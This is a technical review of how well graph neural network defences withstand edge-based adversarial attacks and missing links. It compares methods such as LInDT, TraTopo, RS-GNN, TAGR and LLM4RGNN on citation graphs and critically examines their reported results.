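Pruning does harm when it deletes genuine edges by mistake. If a filter deletes each genuine edge with 30% probability, independently of the others, a node with one edge loses its only neighbour 30% of the time. A node with three edges loses all its neighbours 2.7% of the time, and a node with thirty almost never does. GNN-SVD can cause similar harm without deleting edges outright, because it tends to discard details such as a single edge to an isolated paper.

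An isolated node still has its features, which may be enough to classify a paper with a full abstract but not a new user with an empty profile. The Bayesian label inference in GraphSS does not use a node's neighbours, so missing edges affect it only by making the classifier's probabilities worse.

Dense graphs can also be pruned too heavily. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, GNNGuard deleted every edge of Chameleon, which has an average degree of about 32 but tends to connect dissimilar nodes. Every attack then had a success rate of zero, because false edges can't affect a model that uses no edges. The attacks target only nodes that the defended model classifies correctly, so the success rate doesn't measure how many nodes the model misclassified before the attack.

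### Accuracy by degree under attack

The best evidence that low degree matters comes from comparing nodes within one graph, because the features, classes and training procedure are then the same for all of them. Zügner and colleagues did this for Nettack in 2018. These are the shares of targets that the model classified correctly:

| Degree of the target | Clean graph | After Nettack |
|---|---|---|
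| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Above 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

High-degree nodes survive the attack slightly more often, but almost no nodes survive at any degree. This is because the attacker's budget was the target's degree plus 2, which allowed up to 102 changes for a node with 100 edges and three for a node with one edge. Zügner and colleagues chose this rule because they had noticed that high-degree nodes are harder to attack, so it hides much of the difference that the table is meant to show.

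*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) used a similar budget, the target node's degree plus 3, and treated every node of Cora as a possible target. Its attack caused 77.89% of them to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random changes. Low-degree nodes were easier to attack, but the strongest attack also succeeded on high-degree nodes, where the simpler attacks in the comparison never did.

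The contrast is clearer when the attacker's budget does not grow with degree. *Cluster Attack* (2021) gave the attacker four fake nodes and ten edges regardless of the victims' degrees, and victims with more edges were generally more robust. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes, and their targets included the 10 correctly classified nodes with the highest degrees and the 10 with the lowest. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets, while low-degree targets remained vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences should concentrate on low-degree nodes instead of treating all nodes alike.

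*Structack* (2021) gives theoretical arguments and experimental evidence that attacks on a whole graph do more damage when they concentrate on low-degree nodes, even if the attacker knows only the graph's structure.

The findings above concern the classifier's vulnerability. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether defences repair low-degree nodes less well. It measures the accuracy of GNN-Jaccard and GNN-SVD by node degree on Cora and Citeseer, after using Metattack to add noisy links equal to 25% of the edges. Both defences did worse on nodes with few edges, which are most of the nodes in these graphs.

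However, a plain GCN also did worse on low-degree nodes before any attack. Researchers call this degree bias, and a defence built on a GCN would inherit it even if the defence removed every false edge. To show that defences weaken at low degree, one would have to compare how much of the accuracy lost to the attack they recover at each degree, because degree bias alone could explain a gap in final accuracy.

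Other researchers have tried to reduce degree bias on clean graphs. Tail-GNN, for example, trains a model on nodes with many edges to predict what nodes with few edges are missing. Fang and colleagues point out that such methods rarely account for attacks, and a method that enriches a node's neighbourhood could also amplify a false edge. Their model, De2GNN, removes links between dissimilar nodes throughout the graph but adds links only for low-degree nodes. It also builds a second graph from features alone, which an attack on the edges can't affect, and learns how much to rely on each graph for each node.

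### LInDT's test with missing links and features

Zhuang and Al Hasan tested LInDT on the accidental kind of perturbation by deleting 90% of the affected nodes' links and all of their features. These are the accuracies:

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Amazon Photo | Coauthor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 71.73% | 62.26% | 76.26% | 90.01% | 86.62% |
| GraphSS | 79.32% | 69.77% | 84.03% | 90.81% | 90.15% |
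| LInDT, updated prior only | 79.48% | 69.77% | 84.05% | 91.90% | 91.06% |
| LInDT, random sampler | 79.48% | 69.77% | 84.09% | 91.91% | 91.20% |
| LInDT, majority sampler | 79.48% | 69.77% | 84.10% | 91.91% | 91.22% |
| LInDT, degree-weighted sampler | 79.48% | 69.77% | 84.07% | 91.93% | 91.24% |

The neighbours contributed nothing on Cora or Citeseer and at most 0.18 points elsewhere. This is consistent with the limit that Zhuang and Al Hasan acknowledge and with the vote calculation, since most nodes of degree 3 would have no neighbours left to sample from.

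But that can't be the whole explanation. Some Cora papers should keep a neighbour or two, and three different samplers should produce different labels for at least a few of them. Instead, all four versions of LInDT have the same accuracy on Cora and the same average uncertainty, 27.96%. The samplers probably never changed a label. LInDT uses them only for uncertain labels, so the inferred labels had probably stopped changing and matched the noisy ones.

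The recovered accuracy supports the same conclusion. A node that has lost its features and nearly all its links provides almost no information about its class, yet LInDT reaches 79.48% accuracy on Cora, compared with the GCN's 79.64% on the clean graph. If the noisy labels were predicted beforehand, that would explain this result, as in the attack tests, and we would learn little from it about how well neighbours' votes work on a sparse graph.

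The undefended GCN's accuracy of 71.73% is also oddly high. A GCN gives the same prediction to every node with no features and no edges, and no single topic covers more than about 30% of Cora. If the deletion had left every scored node with neither, accuracy should have been far lower. It probably affected only a minority of them, perhaps one in six if those nodes scored around 30%. The gap of almost 8 points would then come entirely from severe damage to those nodes.

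### Sparse graphs that recover well

Pubmed is the main evidence against a simple link between sparsity and weak defence. Its average degree is about 4.5, far below Amazon Photo's, yet LInDT raised the GCN's accuracy on it from 23.55% to as much as 85.87% under Zhuang and Al Hasan's deliberate attack. A typical Pubmed node has fewer edges than the average suggests. According to *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020), 42.5% of the Pubmed nodes chosen as Nettack targets had a single edge, compared with 21.5% on Cora.

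Neighbours' votes weren't responsible for the recovery, because LInDT had already reached 85.13% without them. Pubmed is simply a good graph for Bayesian label inference. It has only three classes, so the label transition matrix has 9 entries, and there are many nodes from which to estimate them:

| Dataset | Classes | Features | Training labels per class | Test nodes per matrix entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
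| Cora | 7 | 1,433 | 39 | 39 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 3,703 | 55 | 65 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 500 | 657 | 1,534 |
| Amazon Photo | 8 | 745 | 96 | 84 |
| Coauthor | 15 | 6,805 | 122 | 57 |

The last two columns follow from the dataset sizes and the 10/20/70 split in the LInDT experiments. Cora and Citeseer have the fewest labels per class as well as few edges, so a defence may do badly on them because there are too few labels rather than too few neighbours. Amazon Photo and Coauthor do not provide a better comparison for the deliberate attack, because that test used only their low-degree nodes.

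Citeseer, the sparsest of the five graphs, provides more counter-evidence. In *Graph Information Bottleneck*, the edge filter GCN-Jaccard was the best defence there against poisoning, even though half of the Nettack targets had a single edge. About 91% of the structural changes were additions, which typically joined different classes, and the filter could delete many of them before training. This result contradicts Zhuang and Al Hasan's suggestion that edge filters may fail to find suspicious edges in sparse graphs. They didn't test the effect of sparsity separately from other differences between datasets.

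Ngo and colleagues' results agree. When one edge was changed after training, attacks on GNNGuard succeeded on an average of 7.4% of targets on Cora, 3.9% on Citeseer and 3.8% on Pubmed. GCN-Jaccard did much worse, at 20.8%, 19.6% and 28.5%, but Citeseer was not the worst graph for either defence.

Citeseer's 3,703 word features probably help filters tell related papers from unrelated ones. A node that loses its only edge to a filter may also keep the right class because of its text. Filters thus seem to depend more on informative features than on high degrees, and they should be expected to fail on sparse graphs without good features. However, none of these comparisons varies only the number of edges, so they can't measure the effect of sparsity alone.

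### When a few edges change the best answer

The discussion so far assumes that the original label is still correct after an attack. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues test how often this is true on artificial graphs for which they could calculate the best possible answer.

Their graphs come from a contextual stochastic block model, which generates nodes in these steps:

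1. Toss a fair coin to choose the node's class.
2. Draw its features from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the class. The distance between the two centres is K standard deviations, so a larger K means more informative features.
3. Link it to each existing node with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

With 1,000 nodes, this gives an average degree of about 3.9 and a homophily of about 81%, which matches Cora. For each value of K, Gosch and colleagues generated 10 training graphs and added a new node to each one 1,000 times.

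The Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, picks the class that is more probable given the features, the edges and the other nodes' labels. Its calculation resembles the vote at the start of this section. If the classes are equally large, each neighbour multiplies the odds of its own class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, which adds 1.44 to the log-odds. The features add K²/2 on average to the log-odds of the true class.

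If a new node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, its edges contribute 2 × 1.44, or 2.87 using the unrounded value. With K at 1, the features typically add 0.5, for a total of 3.37. Each false edge subtracts 1.44, so the third makes the total negative. The other class is then more probable given everything in the graph, and a classifier that keeps its original answer goes against the evidence. The total turns negative at the sixth false edge with K at 3, and at the eleventh with K at 5.

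Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens when the attacker links the new node to nodes of the other class:

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy with edges | 90.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Best answer changes with 1 false edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
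| With 2 false edges | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| With 3 false edges | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| With as many as the node's degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| With the degree plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses Nettack's budget, which is enough to change the best answer for most nodes unless the features are very informative. A defence that kept every original label under such an attack would have to ignore the evidence from the edges.

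Gosch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. Both start with the model agreeing with the Bayes classifier, which gives the best answer. In an adversarial example, a change to the graph flips the model's answer but not the Bayes classifier's. In an over-robust example, the change flips the Bayes classifier's answer but not the model's. If a model withstands five changes to a node but the Bayes classifier's answer flips at the fourth, only the first three count as useful robustness, and the other two (40%) are over-robustness.

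They tested six kinds of GNN, including the GCN and APPNP, with a deliberately weak attack that links the target node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. With a budget equal to the node's degree and K at 0.5, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Under Nettack, which finds more damaging edges, the share was 11.4%. An ordinary neural network that doesn't use edges makes the same prediction however the edges change, so it sets an upper limit on measured over-robustness. With uninformative features, all the GNNs came close to that limit.

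Adding label propagation reduced the GCN's over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9%, and often improved its resistance to real attacks. The weak attack adds neighbours whose features are much like the target's but whose known labels differ from the target's label. The GCN uses those features, while label propagation uses the labels. When edges mattered, combining label propagation with the network that ignores edges gave the best overall balance between the two kinds of mistake, with edges affecting the prediction only through labels.

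A similar pattern appears in a real dataset, Cora-ML. Gosch and colleagues added similar-looking neighbours from one wrong class to a node until a GCN changed its prediction. The median node with a single edge withstood more than 10 additions. Predictions for low-degree nodes can therefore be easy to change with well-chosen edges but hard to change with poorly chosen ones. No one can calculate the best possible predictions for Cora-ML, so Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust.

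They also prove that a model can classify a newly added node robustly without losing accuracy. If training can reach the Bayes classifier, minimising ordinary errors together with both kinds of robustness error leads to a Bayes classifier. Useful robustness is still limited, and the limit is low for a node with few edges and weak features.

Forged citations don't change what a paper is about, so a defender who wants its real topic has no use for an answer that follows the forgeries. The Bayes classifier in these experiments also assumes that every edge came from the model. A classifier that expected some forgeries would give edges less weight and stay accurate under more of them. For this kind of attack, the results describe how quickly the graph can lose its evidence for the true class.

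In other cases the class does change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an ordinary social media account and uses it for malicious activity while trying to stay undetected. The new links are then evidence about the account. A model that keeps its old prediction misses the takeover, but it still gets credit for robustness if the score is based on unchanged predictions.

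### Limits from community detection

Mathematicians have studied a purer form of the problem, in which an algorithm has to divide the nodes into groups from the edges alone, without features or known labels. For two equally large groups in a stochastic block model, they have proved that an algorithm can do better than chance on very large graphs only if

d(2h − 1)² > 1

where d is the average degree and h the homophily. With h at 0.8, the average degree has to exceed 2.8. Below that, the edges still favour the right groups, but too weakly for any algorithm to find them.

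The formula also shows how much corruption a graph can take before it falls to this limit. Random deletion lowers d. Random additions raise d but lower h, and the loss outweighs the gain. For a homophily of 0.8, the limits are:

| Corruption, as a share of the original edges | Average degree 4 | Average degree 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges deleted at random | 31% | 91% |
| Edges added between random nodes | 44% | 980% |
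| Edges added at random between the two groups | 8% | 39% |

Even when an adversary chooses which edges to change, algorithms can still beat chance if the original graph is above the limit and the adversary changes a small enough share of the edges. That share shrinks to zero as the graph approaches the limit, and sparse graphs are close to the limit before any attack.

Beating chance is also easier than placing every node correctly. In a random graph with an average degree of 4, about 2% of nodes have no edges, so their groups can't be inferred from the graph. Adding nodes doesn't reduce this share if the average degree stays the same. Every node can be placed correctly only if the average degree grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

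Node classifiers have an easier task because they also use features and some known labels. Even a small share of known labels lets an algorithm beat chance below the limit, since some nodes will be near a labelled one. In Gosch and colleagues' artificial graphs, informative features made the edges almost unnecessary. The limits matter most for nodes that have few edges, uninformative features and no labelled nodes nearby, such as new users' accounts.

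## Can predicted links make up for missing edges?

Link prediction estimates which unconnected pairs of nodes should be connected, so it could give a node with few edges more neighbours to learn from. TraTopo, by He and colleagues, uses link prediction and extends LInDT to sparsely connected nodes. It ranks possible neighbours by two scores, both computed from random walks along the edges.

### Random walk with restart and PageRank

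Imagine a walker who starts at node s. At each step, the walker returns to s with probability α and otherwise moves to a random neighbour of the current node. The score of node v is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

r_v = α · 1[v = s] + (1 − α) Σ_u r_u / d_u

The sum runs over the neighbours u of v, d_u is the degree of u, and 1[v = s] is 1 for the start node and 0 for all others. This is a random walk with restart, which gives high scores to nodes that many short paths connect to s.

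PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same kind of walk but restarts at a random node, so the score measures how central a node is in the whole graph rather than how close it is to s. On an undirected graph, the score depends mostly on how many edges a node has. *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* (2012) shows that it is exactly proportional to degree if the walk restarts at each node with probability proportional to its degree.

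For example, suppose paper T has a single edge, to paper A. A also has edges to B and C, and B has an edge to H, which has three other neighbours with no further edges. With α at 0.15, the possible new neighbours of T have these scores:

| Paper | Steps from T | Degree | Random walk with restart | PageRank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
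| H | 3 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Each of H's other neighbours | 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The walk from T ranks B first. PageRank ranks H first by a wide margin, and so does the sum.

But a more distant paper is less likely to share T's class. Suppose Cora's seven classes were equally common and each edge independently joined papers of the same class 81% of the time. Papers two steps apart would then share a class 66% of the time, falling to 55% at three steps and 46% at four. Real citation graphs have clusters of related papers, so the true figures are probably higher, but they should also fall with distance.

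### How TraTopo adds neighbours

TraTopo keeps LInDT's label transition and its rule for deciding which labels are uncertain. In each round it does the following:

1. Find a node that has an uncertain label and fewer than three edges.
2. Collect the nodes two or three steps away, along with their own neighbours, as candidates.
3. Build a subgraph from these nodes and compute both scores within it.
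4. Combine the scores, leave out existing neighbours, and link the node to the ten highest-scoring candidates.
5. Sample a new label from the enlarged neighbourhood with one of LInDT's three samplers.

Uncertain nodes with three or more edges skip the link prediction and sample from the neighbours they already have.

It isn't entirely clear what the second score is, because He and colleagues call it PageRank when they describe the method and Personalized PageRank when they describe the experiments. *Network Essence* (2017) defines Personalized PageRank as PageRank that restarts at chosen nodes, so with one start node it is the same as a random walk with restart. *Personalized PageRank Estimation in Undirected Graphs* (2026) defines it as the chance that a walk from s ends at v if it stops with probability α at each step, which gives the same scores. If the second score were Personalized PageRank,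 TraTopo would be adding a score to itself. Since the two scores led to very different results on Citeseer, the second was presumably ordinary PageRank.

The method also computes shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, which takes time at least proportional to the square of the number of nodes. A search limited to a few steps around each low-degree node would find the same candidates with much less computation.

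### TraTopo against LInDT

He and colleagues ran both methods on Cora, Citeseer and Amazon Photo, using the same three kinds of perturbation as the LInDT paper. They also tested each score separately. These are the accuracies:

| Test | Undefended GCN | LInDT | Walk with restart only | PageRank only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links, Cora | 47.89% | 76.32% | 78.42% | 77.89% | 78.95% |
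| Random links, Citeseer | 24.03% | 60.52% | 63.52% | 51.07% | 52.79% |
| Random links, Amazon Photo | 89.35% | 92.34% | 92.34% | 92.34% | 92.34% |
| Links deleted, Cora | 70.09% | 79.54% | 79.54% | 79.54% | 79.64% |
| Links deleted, Citeseer | 62.60% | 68.87% | 68.87% | 68.87% | 68.87% |
| Links deleted, Amazon Photo | 90.83% | 91.47% | 91.50% | 91.50% | 91.50% |
| Attack, Cora | 61.11% | 77.22% | 77.78% | 77.78% | 77.78% |
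| Attack, Citeseer | 29.73% | 68.02% | 67.57% | 67.57% | 68.92% |
| Attack, Amazon Photo | 82.35% | 85.71% | 85.71% | 85.71% | 85.71% |

With both scores, TraTopo beats LInDT in five tests, ties in three and loses in one, and the loss of 7.7 points is larger than the five gains combined. These results in the table don't support the abstract's claim that TraTopo significantly surpasses its predecessors on sparse graphs.

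The gains also amount to only a few papers. The percentages for Cora under random links match whole numbers out of 190, which would mean that TraTopo classified 150 papers correctly and LInDT 145. By the same reasoning, TraTopo classified two more papers correctly out of 222 on attacked Citeseer and two more out of 1,896 on Cora with deleted links, but 18 fewer out of 233 on Citeseer under random links.

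LInDT did worse here than in its own paper, where it scored over 83% on Cora and over 65% on Citeseer under random links. TraTopo also scored below both figures. Different random links may explain some of the gap, but the variation between experiments is larger than any improvement TraTopo made.

The damage on Citeseer seems to come from PageRank, because the random walk with restart alone improved on LInDT by 3 points. The random links turn a few nodes into hubs, and PageRank favours hubs, so TraTopo may have been linking doubtful papers to the hubs that caused the trouble. This can't be the full explanation, since PageRank alone helped slightly on Cora in the same test.

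### The comparison with other defences

He and colleagues also compare TraTopo with five other methods under random links, where its lead looks large. On Cora, the best rival, GDC, scored 71.18%. The comparison lists TraTopo at 79.64% with an entropy of 21.98%, but the detailed results for the same test give 78.95% and 11.53%. The first pair of figures matches the result with deleted links, so someone probably copied the wrong row. TraTopo would lead on Cora with either score.

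The choice of baselines matters more. In Zhuang and Al Hasan's test with random links, MC Dropout scored higher on both Cora and Citeseer than TraTopo did in the test by He and colleagues, and GNN-Jaccard and RGCN scored higher on Citeseer. The comparison by He and colleagues includes none of these three methods. Pro-GNN scored almost the same in both papers, which suggests that their results are comparable.

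He and colleagues also present TraTopo's low entropy as a strength, but entropy measures only how uncertain a model is, not whether it is right. If a model gives one of Citeseer's six classes a probability of 97% and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 10% of the maximum, even if the chosen class is wrong. Under random links on Citeseer, the undefended GCN had an entropy of 10.81% and misclassified about three papers in four. The most accurate version of TraTopo, which used only the random walk with restart, had the highest entropy, at 55.64%. They list cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, as one of their measures, but the figures they report are average normalised entropies.

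### A walk needs somewhere to go

TraTopo gained almost nothing in the test with deleted links, although it was designed to solve the problem of missing edges. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose every node had three edges and each edge had a 90% chance of being deleted. A node could then reach another node two steps away only if one of its edges survived and the neighbour on that edge kept at least one of its two other edges. The chance of this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²), or 1.9%, for each original edge, and about 5.6% for the node as a whole. The other 94% of nodes would have no candidates for predicted links.

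The real test is probably less severe because some neighbours keep their edges. But He and colleagues also tried predicting links for all uncertain Cora nodes with fewer than four, five or seven edges, and accuracy stayed at 79.64%. They conclude that distant nodes have become irrelevant, but the experiment varied the degree limit, not the distance. More likely, few labels counted as uncertain, as with LInDT in the same kind of test, so TraTopo rarely used its predicted links.

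### Ten guesses against two neighbours

When TraTopo does add links, the guesses can dominate the vote. A node with two edges gets ten new neighbours, and the majority sampler counts all twelve equally. Suppose again that there are two classes and that each genuine neighbour has the right label with probability 0.8, with ties broken at random. The result depends on how often the guessed neighbours have the right label, and on whether their errors are independent:

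| Neighbours in the vote | Guesses independent | Guesses all share one label |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plus ten guesses, each right with probability 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Plus ten guesses, each right with probability 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Plus ten guesses, each right with probability 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Combining independent guesses helps even if each is only slightly better than chance. But TraTopo takes its guesses from one small part of the graph, where label errors tend to occur together. If all ten guesses give the same label, they always outvote the genuine neighbours.

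Forged edges make this worse. In the earlier example, T's only edge goes to A, so all of its candidates are reached through that edge. If an attacker had forged that edge and deleted the real one, every candidate would come from the wrong part of the graph. On a larger graph, TraTopo could add ten more false neighbours to the one the attacker forged.

### Predicting links from features

Node features can help find related nodes without following the edges. Dai, Jin and colleagues use them in RS-GNN, a method for graphs with false edges and very few labels (*Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels*, 2022). They start from the fact that a two-layer GNN learns only from labelled nodes and nodes within two steps of them. With 1% of Citeseer's nodes labelled, this leaves out about 80% of the graph. When they tripled the number of edges by adding random ones, the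 share left out fell to about 30%.

RS-GNN trains a link predictor and a GCN together. The predictor is a small network that turns each node's features x_i into a new list of numbers z_i, and the weight of a possible link is w_ij = ReLU(z_i · z_j). Training minimises

Σ_edges exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/σ²) (w_ij − 1)² + Σ_non-edges exp(‖x_i − x_n‖²/σ²) w_in²

The first sum pushes the weights of existing edges towards 1, and the second pushes the weights of randomly drawn pairs of unlinked nodes towards 0. Dai and colleagues added the exponential factors so that edges between dissimilar nodes, which may be false, would influence training less.

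With their setting of σ = 100, however, these factors have almost no effect when features only record whether a word is present. Two papers with 20 words each and none in common have a squared distance of 40, so the factor is exp(−0.004), or 0.996. RS-GNN's resistance to false edges probably comes from having to predict every edge from features. A minority of edges between unrelated papers can't easily outweigh the pattern in the genuine edges.

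The predictor then scores the links from each node to its existing neighbours and to the other nodes with the most similar features (100 nodes on Cora and 400 on Citeseer). The GCN uses every link with a weight above 0.1. Because links are weighted, doubtful ones count for less, whereas in TraTopo's majority vote each predicted link counts as much as a genuine edge. RS-GNN also encourages similar predictions for two nodes if the link between them has a weight above 0.8.

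These are the results with 1% of the nodes labelled:

| Graph | Cora, GCN | Cora, RS-GNN | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, RS-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 75.3% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| Random changes, 30% of edges | 59.2% | 71.8% | 57.0% | 68.8% |
| Metattack, 15% of edges | 26.8% | 70.8% | 26.6% | 68.0% |
| Nettack, 15% of nodes as targets | 45.3% | 67.8% | 43.9% | 67.2% |

The best rival under Metattack was GNN-Jaccard, which scored 48.3% on Cora and 57.9% on Citeseer.

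Dai and colleagues also tested missing edges directly, by keeping only 20% of Citeseer's edges, or roughly one edge for every four nodes. RS-GNN reached 63.7% accuracy. A GCN reached 54.5% on the same graph and 64.8% with all the edges, so the predicted links made up for nearly all of the loss. This is much better evidence for link prediction than anything in the TraTopo experiments. But the comparison doesn't include a network that ignores edges, so it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy depends on having links at all.

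In another experiment, Dai and colleagues used a GCN as the link predictor, so its predictions depended on the edges as well as the features. RS-GNN then did much worse on altered Cora graphs, because the false edges distorted those predictions. TraTopo's scores depend entirely on the edges, so false edges can distort them too.

RS-GNN has done less well in other researchers' tests. In *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?*, Wang, Kharel and colleagues (2025) found that it scored 63.59% on unaltered Cora with 60% of the nodes labelled, compared with 87.98% for a plain GCN. Some of the gap may be due to settings that suit scarce labels. Even so, adding links can considerably harm a graph that didn't need them.

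### Linking the most similar nodes

A defence can also add similar neighbours without training a link predictor. Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, introduce such a method, called TAGR. For each node, it finds the most similar nodes that are not yet neighbours and links them with the weight

K_ij = exp(−δ_ij² / (σ_i σ_j))

multiplied by a constant that sets the overall strength of the new links. Here δ_ij is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features, and σ_i is the distance from node i to one of its nearest nodes in feature space. The scaling helps papers on unusual topics, which have no very close matches. Two papers at a distance of 0.6 get a weight of 0.37 if σ is 0.6 for both, but 0.64 if it is 0.9 for both.

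TAGR keeps all the original edges and multiplies their weights by between 0.5 and 1.5, depending mainly on how similar the two nodes' features are. It does this once, before ordinary training. The table compares it with a plain GCN and with a learned repair in the style of RS-GNN, using 20 labels per class:

| Dataset | Change | GCN | TAGR | RS-GNN style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 79.9% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
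| Cora | 90% more edges | 67.9% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| Cora | Half the edges deleted | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Citeseer | None | 65.9% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Citeseer | 90% more edges | 56.5% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| Citeseer | Half the edges deleted | 61.9% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| Pubmed | None | 76.5% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Pubmed | 90% more edges | 68.1% | 70.2% | 67.4% |
| Pubmed | Half the edges deleted | 73.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |

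TAGR recovers about a third of the accuracy lost to edge deletion on Cora, but very little on Pubmed. On Citeseer, it scores higher with half the edges missing than the GCN does with all of them. But TAGR also improves on the GCN by 2.1 points on the full Citeseer graph, so nearly half of its 4.5-point gain with half the edges missing is a general improvement. Most of the benefit comes from the predicted links. Removing the reweighting of old edges did not change accuracy on Cora with 90% more edges or on Citeseer with half its edges deleted.

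All these changes were random, so the results don't show how TAGR would perform against a deliberate attack. *Informative Graph Structure Learning* (2026) tested such an attack, using Metattack to change up to 25% of the edges of Cora and Citeseer. It kept half the edges of a learned graph and found that choosing them for the information they add gave better robustness than keeping the most similar neighbours. This makes sense because a neighbour with almost the same features as the node gives a classifier little new information.

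### Language models that propose links

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, use language models that read the papers' texts, both to remove edges and to add them. Their method, LLM4RGNN, has three stages:

1. GPT-4 rates how relevant pairs of papers are to each other, from 1 to 6. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, learns from about 26,500 of these ratings.
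2. The smaller model rates every edge in the attacked graph, and the method deletes those with low ratings.
3. A much smaller network learns from these ratings and scores the pairs without an edge. Each node gets links to its best matches, up to a set number.

The last network is needed because there are so many pairs. The researchers estimate that rating every pair in Pubmed with GPT-4 would cost about $9.72 million.

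After Metattack changed 20% of the edges, a GCN reached 78.68% accuracy on Cora and 71.07% on Citeseer with edge removal alone. Adding predicted links raised this to 81.41% and 74.12%. On Cora, the method added 9,878 links to a graph that originally had about 5,300, so most edges in the repaired graph were predictions. They still helped, probably because they came from the papers' texts and not from the attacked edges.

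Wang, Kharel and colleagues removed edges, labels, features and whole nodes from Cora, separately and together. When the damage was modest, methods that used a language model to write extra text or extra nodes did no better than much simpler ones, such as filling in missing features from neighbours. The language-model methods helped more when the damage was severe. With two kinds of damage at 90% each, LLM4NG, which generates additional labelled nodes, scored 62.19%, compared with 48.53% for a plain GCN.

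Their own method, RoGRAD, has a language model write new papers for each class and revise them if they are too repetitive or off-topic. The method links each new paper to similar real ones. During training, the language model also compares a paper with its closest matches and selects which pairs to connect or disconnect. RoGRAD raised a GCN's accuracy on the undamaged graph from 87.98% to 89.39% on Cora and from 86.36% to 96.29% on Pubmed.

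The Pubmed gain is surprisingly large for a graph with nothing to repair. RoGRAD retrieves papers of the same class from a store that covers all nodes, and sorts matches by their labels. If the code doesn't exclude test nodes from these steps, the true labels of those nodes could influence the links. Wang and colleagues would need to rule this out before the result counts as evidence for the method.

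### Attacking the link predictor

An attacker who knows how a defence chooses links can try to influence the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this threat on Pubmed by giving the attacker the tuned Mistral-7B. The attacker added only edges that the model rated 4 or higher, so that the defence would not remove them. With a 10% budget, this attack lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 85.62% to 81.51%, and LLM4RGNN raised it back to 84.82%. An unrestricted Metattack lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy to 67.54%, so restricting the attacker to plausible edges prevented most of the damage.

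That attack targeted the model that removes edges. An attack on the network that adds edges could need a smaller edge budget, because the defence itself would create the harmful links. Against TraTopo, an attacker could build a hub three steps from the victim so that PageRank selects it as a new neighbour. Against TAGR or RS-GNN, an attacker could open an account with a copy of the victim's profile and link it to accounts of another class. The copy would rank among the victim's most similar nodes, so the defence might connect the two without the attacker changing any of the victim's edges.

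## How far can reported robustness be trusted?

Most of the figures for edge filters and label repair come from attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The experimenter runs Nettack or Metattack against a GCN and then tests the defence on the altered graph. This shows how well the defence copes with those particular edges, but an attacker who knew about the defence would choose others. Suppose 1,000 different false edges could each flip a prediction, and a filter removes 990 of them. An attack planned on a GCN will probably pick one of the 990, so the filter looks almost perfect, even though an adaptive attack could succeed with any of the remaining ten.

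Reported robustness had already proved unreliable for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting attacks, and Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues cite both results in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and test graph defences in a similar way.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

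Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that researchers had tested almost none of them with an adaptive attack. They chose seven that cover the main approaches, usually the most cited of each kind, and fixed the choice before running any experiments. This report has not yet described two of the seven, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. GRAND trains on copies of the graph with the features of random nodes removed, and penalises differences between the predictions for the copies. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted average of a node's neighbours with something close to a median, so outliers have less influence.

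The attacker in these tests knows everything, including the defence and its weights, and usually uses a gradient attack such as PGD. If part of the defence blocks or distorts the gradient, the attacker replaces that part with a smoother approximation to search for edges to change, then tests those changes on the complete defence.

| Defence | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|
| GNN-Jaccard | Considers only edges that the filter would keep |
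| GNN-SVD | Favours edges that survive the low-rank approximation |
| RGCN | Uses ordinary gradients, with one constant raised during poisoning to avoid numerical errors |
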